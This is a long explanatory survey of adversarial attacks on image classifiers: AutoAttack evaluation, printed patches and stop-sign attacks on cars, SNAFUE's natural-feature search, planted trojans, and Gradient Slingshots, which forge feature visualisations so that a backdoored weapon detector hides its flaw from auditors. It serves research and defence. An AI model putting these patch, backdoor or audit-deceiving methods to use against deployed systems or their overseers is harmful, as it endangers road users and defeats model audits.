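By 2020 researchers had published dozens of defences, and had usually measured the robust accuracy themselves. PGD has many settings, including the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Poor settings weaken the attack and make the defence look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could get this wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

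**APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the cross-entropy loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Users therefore don't have to guess a step size, and a bad guess is a common cause of weak attacks.

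**Targeted APGD with a logit ratio.** Cross-entropy can fail when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every answer unchanged, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The second attack avoids this with the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

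For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all three logits by 1,000, the ratio is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The **targeted FAB** attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as Carlini-Wagner does. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It works from the logits rather than a loss, so it can succeed on some networks where the gradient of the loss is useless.

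The last part, **Square Attack**, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the picture, keeps those that help the attack, and stops after at most 5,000 queries. It is mainly used to expose defences that hide or scramble their gradients without becoming more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) points out that an attack with access to the weights should normally do better than one without. If Square Attack does better than the others, the gradients are probably misleading.

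Four of the CIFAR-10 defences Croce and Hein tested show why one attack isn't enough. They come from Mądry and colleagues and from teams led by Matan Atzmon, Chang Xiao and Tianyu Pang. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Figure in the defence's paper |
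|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On Atzmon's network, the attack using cross-entropy loss finds almost no adversarial images because nearly all of the loss's gradients are zero. On Xiao's network, FAB fails completely, and Square does better than any of the attacks that use gradients. That network's accuracy is lower under all the attacks combined than under Square alone, because the other attacks fool it on some images that Square doesn't.

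### Why a fixed test replaced each paper's own

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, and a figure 0.03 points higher for the other. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Many defences that had seemed to improve on Mądry and colleagues' training method turned out to be worse.

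Researchers who build a defence also have little incentive to keep strengthening the attacks they test it with once the results look good. A fixed test avoids this problem and makes scores easier to compare, because every network faces the same attacks with the same settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also stresses how much measured robustness depends on the details of an attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack for its rankings, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool there.

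The paper that introduced AutoAttack presented it as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. A defence with an unusual mechanism may need an attack designed for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also mentions the criticisms that a detector can easily recognise AutoAttack's perturbations and that the results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters for real attackers who want to avoid notice, but it doesn't change whether a classifier gives the right answer within the perturbation budget.

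### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

An attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the network, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. If attacks fool a network on 550 of 1,000 test images, its true robust accuracy on all 1,000 is at most 45%.

Finding out how much lower the true figure might be requires a lower bound, which comes from a mathematical proof that no permitted change causes an error. Croce and Hein's tests included one MNIST network with such a proof. Its designers had verified a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value was somewhere in that 0.64-point range. For most networks the proofs are much weaker or don't exist, and nobody knows how far the true accuracy is below the measured one.

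### Cheaper and stronger tests since AutoAttack

AutoAttack is slow, so some researchers trim it. An image that withstands every attack takes 1,900 gradient steps plus up to 5,000 queries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts each search from 100 steps to 40, and tests only a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, which is enough to matter when a paper claims an improvement of half a point over another method's leaderboard score.

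Two attacks from 2024 ran faster without this loss. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses which wrong classes to target by treating the network as nearly linear, then runs APGD on them. In its tests, it ran five times faster than AutoAttack and fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, maximised the gap in probability, rather than in logits, between the leading wrong class and the correct class. This attack came close to AutoAttack's results in 3% of the time. Combined with targeted APGD, it took 25% of AutoAttack's time and gave robust accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 networks they tested.

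Xie and colleagues also ran 17 attacks together on ten leading CIFAR-10 defences to see how much AutoAttack had missed. For nine of them, robust accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. For the tenth, it was 0.99 points lower, at 67.07% instead of 68.06%. AutoAttack's figures for strong, conventional defences thus seem fairly accurate, at least when checked against other attacks of the same general type.

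More recent work compares attacks over a range of perturbation budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and scores it by how close its perturbations come to the smallest ones that any tested attack found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to assemble groups of attacks that, like Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest successful change. A single run of such an attack estimates robust accuracy at every budget, because if it finds an error at distance d from an image, that image counts as correctly classified at budgets below d and misclassified from d upwards.

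Scionis and colleagues chose their groups of attacks using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. A score of 100% means a test did as well, across all budgets, as their whole pool of attacks run at full length. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 defences, while their largest group scored between 99.1% and 99.9% and matched or beat AutoAttack on ten. The difference was larger under L2, where AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7% and theirs was 98.4%. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at about ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines, which may account for some of the smaller differences.

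Although these gains in strength were small, the choice of budget considerably changed how defences ranked. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two when they varied the L-infinity budget. A network can also score well under one norm and poorly under another, since it may withstand faint changes to every pixel but fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a great deal.

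## Printed patches and features drawn by an image generator

A faint perturbation works only if it reaches the model almost exactly as the attacker computed it. This is easy with an image file but hard with a camera, because a small difference in distance, angle or light can change pixel values by far more than 8/255. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible change instead. They allowed any pixel values within one region of the picture and searched for a single pattern that works in almost any scene. An attacker can print such a pattern as a sticker and put it near an object, without touching the object or knowing what else the camera will capture.

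### Averaging over scenes, positions and angles

The search uses a function A(p, x, l, t), which rotates and resizes a patch p as t specifies and pastes it over a photograph x at location l. For a target class ŷ, the attacker looks for

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class, E is the average over randomly chosen photographs, locations, sizes and rotations, and "argmax" picks the patch with the highest average. The program pastes the current patch into a batch of photographs at random places and angles, then uses backpropagation to find how each pixel of the patch affects P. It adjusts the patch to raise the average P and repeats with a new batch.

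Adjustments that help only against one background or at one angle raise the target's score in a few of the pasted images and may lower it in others, so they contribute little to the average. Adjustments that help in almost every image accumulate. The finished patch therefore depends little on any particular scene and should also work in scenes outside the training set, just as a classifier trained on many photographs can label new ones.

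Using the logarithm also favours patches that work consistently across scenes. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.99 in three scenes and 0.0001 in a fourth, and another gives it 0.5 in all four. The first has the higher average probability (0.74 against 0.5), but the search ranks the second higher because its average log-probability is −0.69, against −2.31 for the first.

Printing and photographing a sticker changes its size, tilts it and blurs its finest detail. This ruins a pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment. A patch optimised over many random sizes and angles cannot depend on that alignment, but it is protected only against the kinds of change included in the optimisation. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, and they did not optimise the patch for the colours a printer can reproduce.

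The averaging method comes from Anish Athalye and colleagues, who called it Expectation over Transformation.

### The toaster sticker

In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. The network VGG16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch on five networks, including VGG16, so this was a white-box test.

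They also digitally pasted patches into random ImageNet images, testing each patch size on 400 images. They optimised some patches against one network, some against all five, and some against four before testing them on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which made the networks classify the image as a toaster far less often than the optimised patches did.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch fools networks because of how ImageNet labels its pictures. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object stands out most. The patch may stand out more to the network than any real object does. The researchers also made the patch resemble a tie-dye peace sign without losing much of its effect.

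The sticker worked less well on a phone app whose model had not been used to train it. It fooled the app only when it filled a large part of the picture, which may be partly due to the printed colours.

### Glasses, a turtle and stop signs

Physical attacks began slightly earlier, in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues found that some faintly perturbed pictures still fooled classifiers after printing. The same year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues made patterned glasses that caused face-recognition software to mistake the wearer for a chosen person. Each pair was designed for only one wearer's face at a fixed orientation. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a subtly altered surface, and networks misclassified it as a rifle from various angles and distances.

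Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues made altered stop signs by printing a whole sign as a poster or putting stickers on one. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes the stickers as imitating graffiti, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) says they had high success rates against standard sign classifiers in varied outdoor conditions.

These were research models, and some are very easy to fool. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested LISA-CNN, a research classifier for US street signs, on Street View pictures. One plain black or white sticker in the right place could make the model choose a wrong class with up to 90% confidence. A plain sticker has no pattern that could resemble another sign, so it probably works by hiding part of the sign or changing its apparent shape.

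### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign recognition in a car. Later studies usually tested at most one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025.

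The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. On the roof of a car park, they drove them at 5 miles per hour past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. They recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, including one that Eykholt's team had designed for object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture. They computed each attack on two surrogate models. Counting only the signs each car could read, this made 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, and they tried each one three times.

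Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on stop signs with the same car, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on unfamiliar models. None of the three teams had released its code, so differences between the recreated attacks and the originals could explain some of the gap, although the recreated attacks did well on the models used to compute them.

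Wang and colleagues found another possible reason. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car register a false sign needs to succeed only once.

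If an attack succeeds with probability q at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a real sign: q^m

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 0.5 and five moments, the first is about 3% and the second about 97%. Successive camera images look alike, so the moments are probably not independent and the real gap may be smaller. But the calculation shows why a success rate averaged over video frames can be misleading. Averaged over distances, the three hiding attacks had white-box success rates of 47.5% to 87.1%. After allowing for the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues estimated rates of 5.2% to 45.1%.

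Memory can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign detection and the only car that failed had it. The cars' detectors must also differ in other ways that affect the results, and manufacturers do not publish those differences.

In a later test, Ma, Wang and colleagues used a text-to-image model to draw pictures that a sign detector mistakes for a sign (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each set-up. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that was not there. This is compatible with the earlier 6.67%, because creating a false sign is the easier goal when a car stores what it has detected. Two cars are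 too few to show how common the weakness is.

The posters did not simply show the signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained the real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. To see what detectors and people rely on, Ma and colleagues generated stop-sign attacks with one property removed at a time:

| Property removed | People who recognised a stop sign | Images the detector labelled "stop sign" |
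|---|---|---|
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| All, including pattern | 16% | 54% |

People seem to depend most on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour. The figures are only a rough guide, because each row uses three generated images and the researchers optimised them to fool a detector. The detector labelled more than half of the images with none of the sign's usual properties "stop sign", so it must have been responding to something else in them.

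Reports on other kinds of camera are harder to assess. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a human-shaped umbrella to draw three consumer drones too close, and two of them crashed. The umbrella was a simple decoy and did not carry the pattern the researchers had optimised on models they had full access to. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying the test "proved it was effective", but gives no success rate.

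### Changing a generator's activations instead of pixels

A patch optimised pixel by pixel often looks like coloured noise. It shows that an attack is possible but gives people little idea of what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues wanted patches that people could describe. In the 2021 paper that included the elephant comparison, they optimised the activations inside BigGAN, an image generator, and used its output as the patch.

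A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. Changing activations partway through can alter a texture or part of an object, because the remaining layers turn the change into shapes and colours the generator has learned to draw. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to these activations and keeps the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed. To work out how to adjust δ, the attacker backpropagates the classifier's loss through the classifier and the later layers of the generator.

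They tested three ways of putting the result into an image:

- For a patch, the generator draws a square, and the program pastes it over one-sixteenth of a photograph.
- For a region attack, the starting picture is itself generated. The program replaces a square block of activations in one layer, and the later layers draw the whole scene, including the new feature.
- For a freely shaped patch, the program compares the pictures before and after a region attack, smooths the difference and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. It cuts out that shape and can paste it anywhere in another photograph.

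Square patches generally worked best. As in the toaster attack, the search averages over source images, transformations and, for the pasted patches, locations. It minimises

E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R ]

where C is the classifier under attack, L is the cross-entropy for the target class and R is a set of penalties on the feature's appearance.

One penalty, total variation, measures differences between neighbouring pixels and discourages fine noise. The others are optional. The second penalises patches that look artificial to a network trained to tell BigGAN's pictures from real photographs. The third is the entropy of a classifier's output for the patch alone. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so reducing it encourages the patch to look like one definite thing. The last penalises the patch if a classifier identifies it as the target when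 shown the patch alone.

Without that last term, an attack meant to produce the answer "fly" might just draw a fly. The classifier would then be correct, and the attack wouldn't reveal an unexpected association. The terms don't specify what the patch should look like instead, so its appearance depends on what the search finds.

To compare versions of the method, Casper and colleagues made 250 patches with each, chose the target classes at random, and tested each patch on 100 photographs. They kept only patches that the network did not classify as the target when shown alone. Patches optimised directly in pixels, without the generator or the optional penalties, were the least effective. This is not quite a fair test of the toaster method, because the pixel patches also had to be smooth and could not resemble the target. When ordinary photographs of the target class were pasted in at the same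 size, the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%.

### How well the generated patches survived printing

For the physical test, Casper and colleagues made another 100 patches with all the penalties and printed the ten that produced the highest average confidence in the target class in digital tests. They photographed each beside nine everyday objects, including a backpack, a lemon and a pair of sunglasses. The network classified all nine objects correctly without a patch.

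Across the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 31.2%, with a standard deviation of 31.8 percentage points. This was more than half the patches' digital average, so they kept much of their effect when printed, though they worked well in some photographs and poorly in others. The average covers only the best tenth of the patches, so a typical one would probably do worse.

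### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper and colleagues made two kinds of patch to get a ResNet50 classifier to label a bee as a fly. The patches optimised directly in pixels showed fine, repetitive patterns with no clear objects. The patches made with an image generator showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network treats a bee together with colourful balls as evidence for a fly.

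Researchers can test that idea on new pictures. If it is right, other objects with coloured circles should also push the model from "bee" towards "fly", and similar objects without the circles should not. Pixel noise does not allow this test, because a person who cannot say what the pattern contains cannot choose another object that shares it.

But the description may be wrong even when the patch works. The circles might be incidental, and some barely visible texture might cause most of the effect. An ordinary photograph of an object, like the baseball in the activation atlas test, avoids this problem.

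The researchers chose a traffic light. In their main example, the network classified a photograph as "bee" with 55% confidence, then as "fly" with 97% confidence after they pasted in the traffic light.

The test supports the idea but doesn't fully confirm it. The researchers tried up to ten natural patches for each pair of classes on 50 source images, then displayed the six images on which the target confidence rose most. Images selected this way can show that the error occurs, but not how often. A traffic light also has a dark casing and a distinctive outline, so the circles may not be the cause. Pasting in coloured balls, or the same traffic light with its lamps painted over, would help separate these explanations.

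The features also depend on the source class. When Casper and colleagues started from photographs of traffic lights instead of bees and again aimed for "fly", the search produced different features. Pictures of the class "fly" alone could not show this difference. The method still needs a person to interpret the patch and pick an object, a step that later work automated ("Searching automatically for ordinary objects that cause errors").

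### Attacks simple enough to draw by hand

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, limited the attack to one or three thin black curves. Four control points set the shape of each curve, and a program moved the points to lower the correct class's score. During the search, the program slightly shifted and distorted the drawing at random so that the doodle would still work if drawn with an unsteady hand. Once a doodle worked, the program tried to make it smaller.

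The researchers attacked 400 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks. Twenty people then used drawing software to copy every doodle that had succeeded. The computer's three-curve doodles fooled a ResNet-50 on 247 photographs, and the human copies fooled it on 208 of those. For a vision transformer, the figures were 171 and 131. Far fewer copies worked when the program left out the random distortions.

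Some doodles were simple enough to summarise as a rule. For example, three small circles on a helicopter changed the ResNet's classification to "airplane". Nara and Matsui drew three circles on other photographs of helicopters, without copying the original doodle exactly, and got the same error. They don't say how many attempts failed, so the rule may hold only for some helicopters.

A rule like this can describe what to draw without explaining why it works. In one photograph of a crab, the doodle covered the part that had most influenced the classifier, which then labelled the picture "ant". A map of the regions that affected this new answer highlighted one of the crab's legs. Nara and Matsui suggest that the leg resembled an ant's. If so, the doodle only had to hide the better evidence for a crab and did not have to look like an ant.

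## Searching automatically for ordinary objects that cause errors

People found the baseball and the traffic light by looking at generated pictures, guessing which objects they resembled and trying those objects. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 pairs of a source and a target class, far too many to search by hand, and a person tries only the objects that come to mind. In 2022 Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search with a program called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

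The search reproduced nine earlier attacks. Six came from the activation atlas and the generated patches of Casper, Nadeau and colleagues. Evan Hernandez and colleagues had found the other three with a program that describes in plain language what a unit responds to, and had designed each for a single photograph. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had made similar attacks on networks that did not use ImageNet. Outside research, people have used the same idea to get pornographic pictures past content filters by inserting small images into them.

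### How SNAFUE chooses an object

For a given source class and target class, the program works in four steps:

1. It makes 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, penalising any resemblance to the target class, and keeps the ten that work best.
2. It runs these ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the network under attack and records the activations in the last hidden layer. An image's list of activations there is its embedding.
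3. It takes the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch. It leaves out images for which the target class is among the network's ten highest-scoring answers.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

The network computes its logits directly from the last hidden layer, so images with similar embeddings provide similar evidence about the class. If a synthetic patch makes the network label a photocopier "printer", a photograph with a similar embedding may do the same. In the researchers' example, the photographs that did this were of cats.

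The program measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, but gives some units more weight than others. If a unit's activation across the ten synthetic patches has mean m and standard deviation s, its weight is 1 − s/m, or zero when s is larger than m. For example, a unit with a mean of 2 gets a weight of 0.75 if its standard deviation is 0.5, and zero if its standard deviation is 3. This weighting focuses the search on what the successful patches have in common.

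Comparing embeddings saves computation. Pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs would require running the network on about 13 million pictures for each pair of classes, but SNAFUE needs only 15,000. The program also embeds the natural images once and reuses the results for every pair. It spends most of its running time making the synthetic patches.

### Results for similar classes

For most of the nine earlier attacks, SNAFUE's images showed features similar to those people had picked, along with some that nobody had noticed.

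The researchers then ran a broader search on a ResNet-18. For each of the 1,000 classes, they chose as targets the five other classes the network most confused with it, and kept ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs. Each patch covered about 15% of the picture. A patch met their standard if it changed the network's answer to the target class in at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting any the network already misclassified that way. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) met this standard. The best patch met it for 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or about 19%. In all but one of the pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph.

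As a control, they cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% succeeded, a higher rate than the search achieved. SNAFUE's images are not unusually powerful, then, and pasting in part of a printer is a better way to get the answer "printer". But part of a printer, unlike a cat, is legitimate evidence for that answer. SNAFUE's images succeeded about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target object, which is striking because the network does not classify those images on their own as the target.

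In the earlier experiments with generated patches, pasting photographs of the target class had almost no effect. The higher success rate here is probably due to the larger patches, the choice of classes that the network already confuses, and the screening, which keeps only the best few of many attempts. When the classes are this similar, covering part of the source object may sometimes be enough to change the network's answer. A second control, with 300 natural images chosen at random and screened in the same way, would show how much the similarity search contributes.

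### From clothing to traffic

The search did much worse on unrelated classes. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell tried to make the network label photographs from ten clothing classes, which often include people, as one of ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs. They chose these classes because a car that fails to detect pedestrians is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches fooled the network on at least half of the source photographs. About 54% fooled it on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 class pairs had at least one such patch.

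The synthetic patches for the same pairs usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs. The network can therefore be made to confuse these classes, but the search found almost no ordinary picture that does so reliably. The right objects may have been missing from the collection, or SNAFUE may have failed to pick them out. The synthetic patches may also combine patterns that rarely occur together in one real object. The result is somewhat reassuring about accidental errors caused by the ordinary objects that fill a street scene. It offers little reassurance about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can print a synthetic patch.

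### Biased data and overlapping features

Casper and colleagues sort the errors into two kinds, one of which comes from biases in the training data. Pictures of cats make the network label envelopes "carton", presumably because cats often sit in cardboard boxes, and pictures of young children make it label tandem bicycles "tricycle". These errors resemble the earlier one in which noodles made a frying pan look like a wok.

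Other errors seem to come from the way the network represents images. The network treats black-and-white birds as evidence for killer whales, parallel lines as evidence for spatulas, and red or orange cars as evidence for fiddler crabs. These seem to be multi-use features, like the baseball's stitching, since the objects share colours or patterns but seldom appear together. Sorting the errors by cause in this way relies on what seems plausible. Counting the cats in the training photographs of cartons would test the first explanation, and retraining the network without those photographs would test it better.

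Some results have no clear explanation. When SNAFUE searched for images that would make the network mistake one breed of brown dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla, it returned pictures with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Any of these might have caused the error. For damselflies and dragonflies, the images had no obvious theme. SNAFUE also fails to filter out some images that resemble the target. It chose pictures of African elephants to make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant.

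The search may also miss weaknesses. Varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference to the success rate, probably because the patches were so similar. Patches that exploit the same weakness lead to the same kind of natural image, so the program may never find a second weakness between the two classes.

A person still has to describe what the chosen images have in common. The researchers tried to automate this too, using one model to caption each image and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black-and-white birds, the summary mentioned birds but left out the colouring, which was probably the important part.

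### Testing the tools on planted flaws

When a network makes a natural error, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, dealt with this by planting flaws called trojans in a network and asking people to find them. A trojan links a trigger in the image to a wrong answer.

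They trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through ImageNet after altering a small share of the images or labels. This planted 12 trojans of three types:

- Four used a small inserted picture as the trigger. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the image produced the answer "bullfrog".
- Four used a visual style. Redrawing an image in the style of elephant skin produced "ice cream".
- Four used an object that already appeared in the photograph. The researchers relabelled about 1 training image in 1,500 for each of these, so that photographs containing a fork, for instance, carried the label "cicada".

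The first two types worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers then used nine tools, including SNAFUE, to generate or select pictures that might reveal each trigger. A separate group of 100 people tested each tool, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at a tool's ten best pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best success rate was 49%. Among the individual tools, SNAFUE, two versions of the generated patches and one form of feature visualisation did best. None of the tools helped people find the style trojans. Pictures of what individual units inside the network respond to helped less than pictures of the class as a whole.

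Researchers separately tested 16 tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. These had an easier task, because the images already contained the trigger. Only one tool consistently marked the trigger's position more accurately than a simple program that draws the edges in a picture. That tool covers each part of the image in turn and measures the effect on the answer.

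These scores may overstate how well the tools would find natural flaws, because networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, since a picture that only vaguely resembles a fork may be enough to choose "fork" from a list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants tried, without the list, to name four more triggers. All four were natural objects that the organisers had kept secret. The table shows each entry's guesses.

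| Secret trigger | Planted answer | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | wooden spoon |
| Carrot | drum | barrel | carrot | basket | carrot | carrot |
| Chair | coho salmon | white dog | chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Potted plant | punching bag | boxing gloves | Christmas tree | potted plant | potted plant | flowerpot |

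SNAFUE's entry found one of the four planted flaws. Two of its wrong guesses are easy to understand, because a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with punching bags. The network may well use both associations, but neither was planted. A search for anything that supports a class will tend to find the class's ordinary associations first.

TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 found all four triggers. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the altered network's activation space, then calculates how fast a class's logit rises along that direction. It repeats this for a long list of words and compares the results with those from an ordinary ImageNet network. If "carrot" raises the logit for "drum" only in the altered network, for example, carrots are probably the trigger. RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, generates patches and also compares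 the altered network with a clean one. It also set a record on the multiple-choice test.

Having a clean network for comparison is a large advantage that a search for natural flaws would not have. If a network learns from its training data to treat cats as evidence of cartons, another network trained on the same data will probably learn the same thing, so comparing the two will not reveal the flaw. The competition's results are therefore better evidence about finding sabotage than about finding ordinary mistakes. Even with these new methods, the style trojans remained hard to find.

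### Visualisations that hide a flaw

Many of these tools rely on optimised pictures. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that someone who can retrain the network can make such a picture show something unrelated while barely changing how the network responds to photographs.

The trick works because the optimisation starts from random noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. The forger changes the network's behaviour only along this route. If q is the image at some stage and t is the picture the forger wants to appear, the forger trains the feature's activation along the route to follow

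activation = C − (γ/2) ‖t − q‖²

where C and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(t − q), which points straight from the current image to the forged one. With a step size of s, each step covers a fraction sγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about 12% of the distance remains after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. A second part of the training penalises changes in the network's activations on real photographs.

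In one test, the researchers altered a ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" feature showed the fur and eyes of a Dalmatian and the green of a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The visualisation reproduced parts of the intended picture but not its layout. On smaller networks and images, the match could be nearly perfect.

In a second, more worrying example, they trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with false labels, so that it classified every assault rifle as "non-weapon". An auditor who visualised the features behind that answer would normally see a rifle and discover the problem. After the manipulation, the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still misclassified every rifle, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

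A simple check is to look at the real photographs that activate the feature most. In the rifle example, about 91 of the top 100 were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. The check works because the forger has to preserve the network's behaviour on photographs to avoid being noticed.

For the same reason, copy/paste attacks are harder to fake than visualisations. SNAFUE tests real objects in real photographs before it reports them, so a forgery might make it miss a flaw but could not make a harmless object seem to cause errors. The results of Bareeva and colleagues matter mainly for audits of models whose developers might want to mislead the auditor. They give no reason to doubt the baseball example, because nobody had tampered with that network and pasting in the ball confirmed the guess.

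### Searches with diffusion models and language models

Newer searches follow the same plan as SNAFUE but use much stronger image generators and far larger collections of photographs. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For example, they asked the model "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and searched for pictures without leopards that got the answer "yes".

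DASH uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. It adjusts the input to this model to minimise

−log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term rewards pictures that fool the vision-language model. The second uses a separate object detector to penalise pictures that contain the object.

The program makes 50 such pictures for each object. It then searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for the 20 photographs most similar to each picture. It keeps the photographs that fool the model and in which the detector finds no sign of the object. To check that the error is systematic, it looks for 50 more photographs similar to each one it kept, then groups the successful ones into clusters.

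The researchers ran this on three vision-language models and 380 objects, alongside a simpler version that retrieves photographs using descriptions from a language model. The version with optimised pictures found 11,756 clusters and the one with written descriptions found 7,525, for a total of over 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some images may be counted more than once, because the total combines the results for all three models and both versions.

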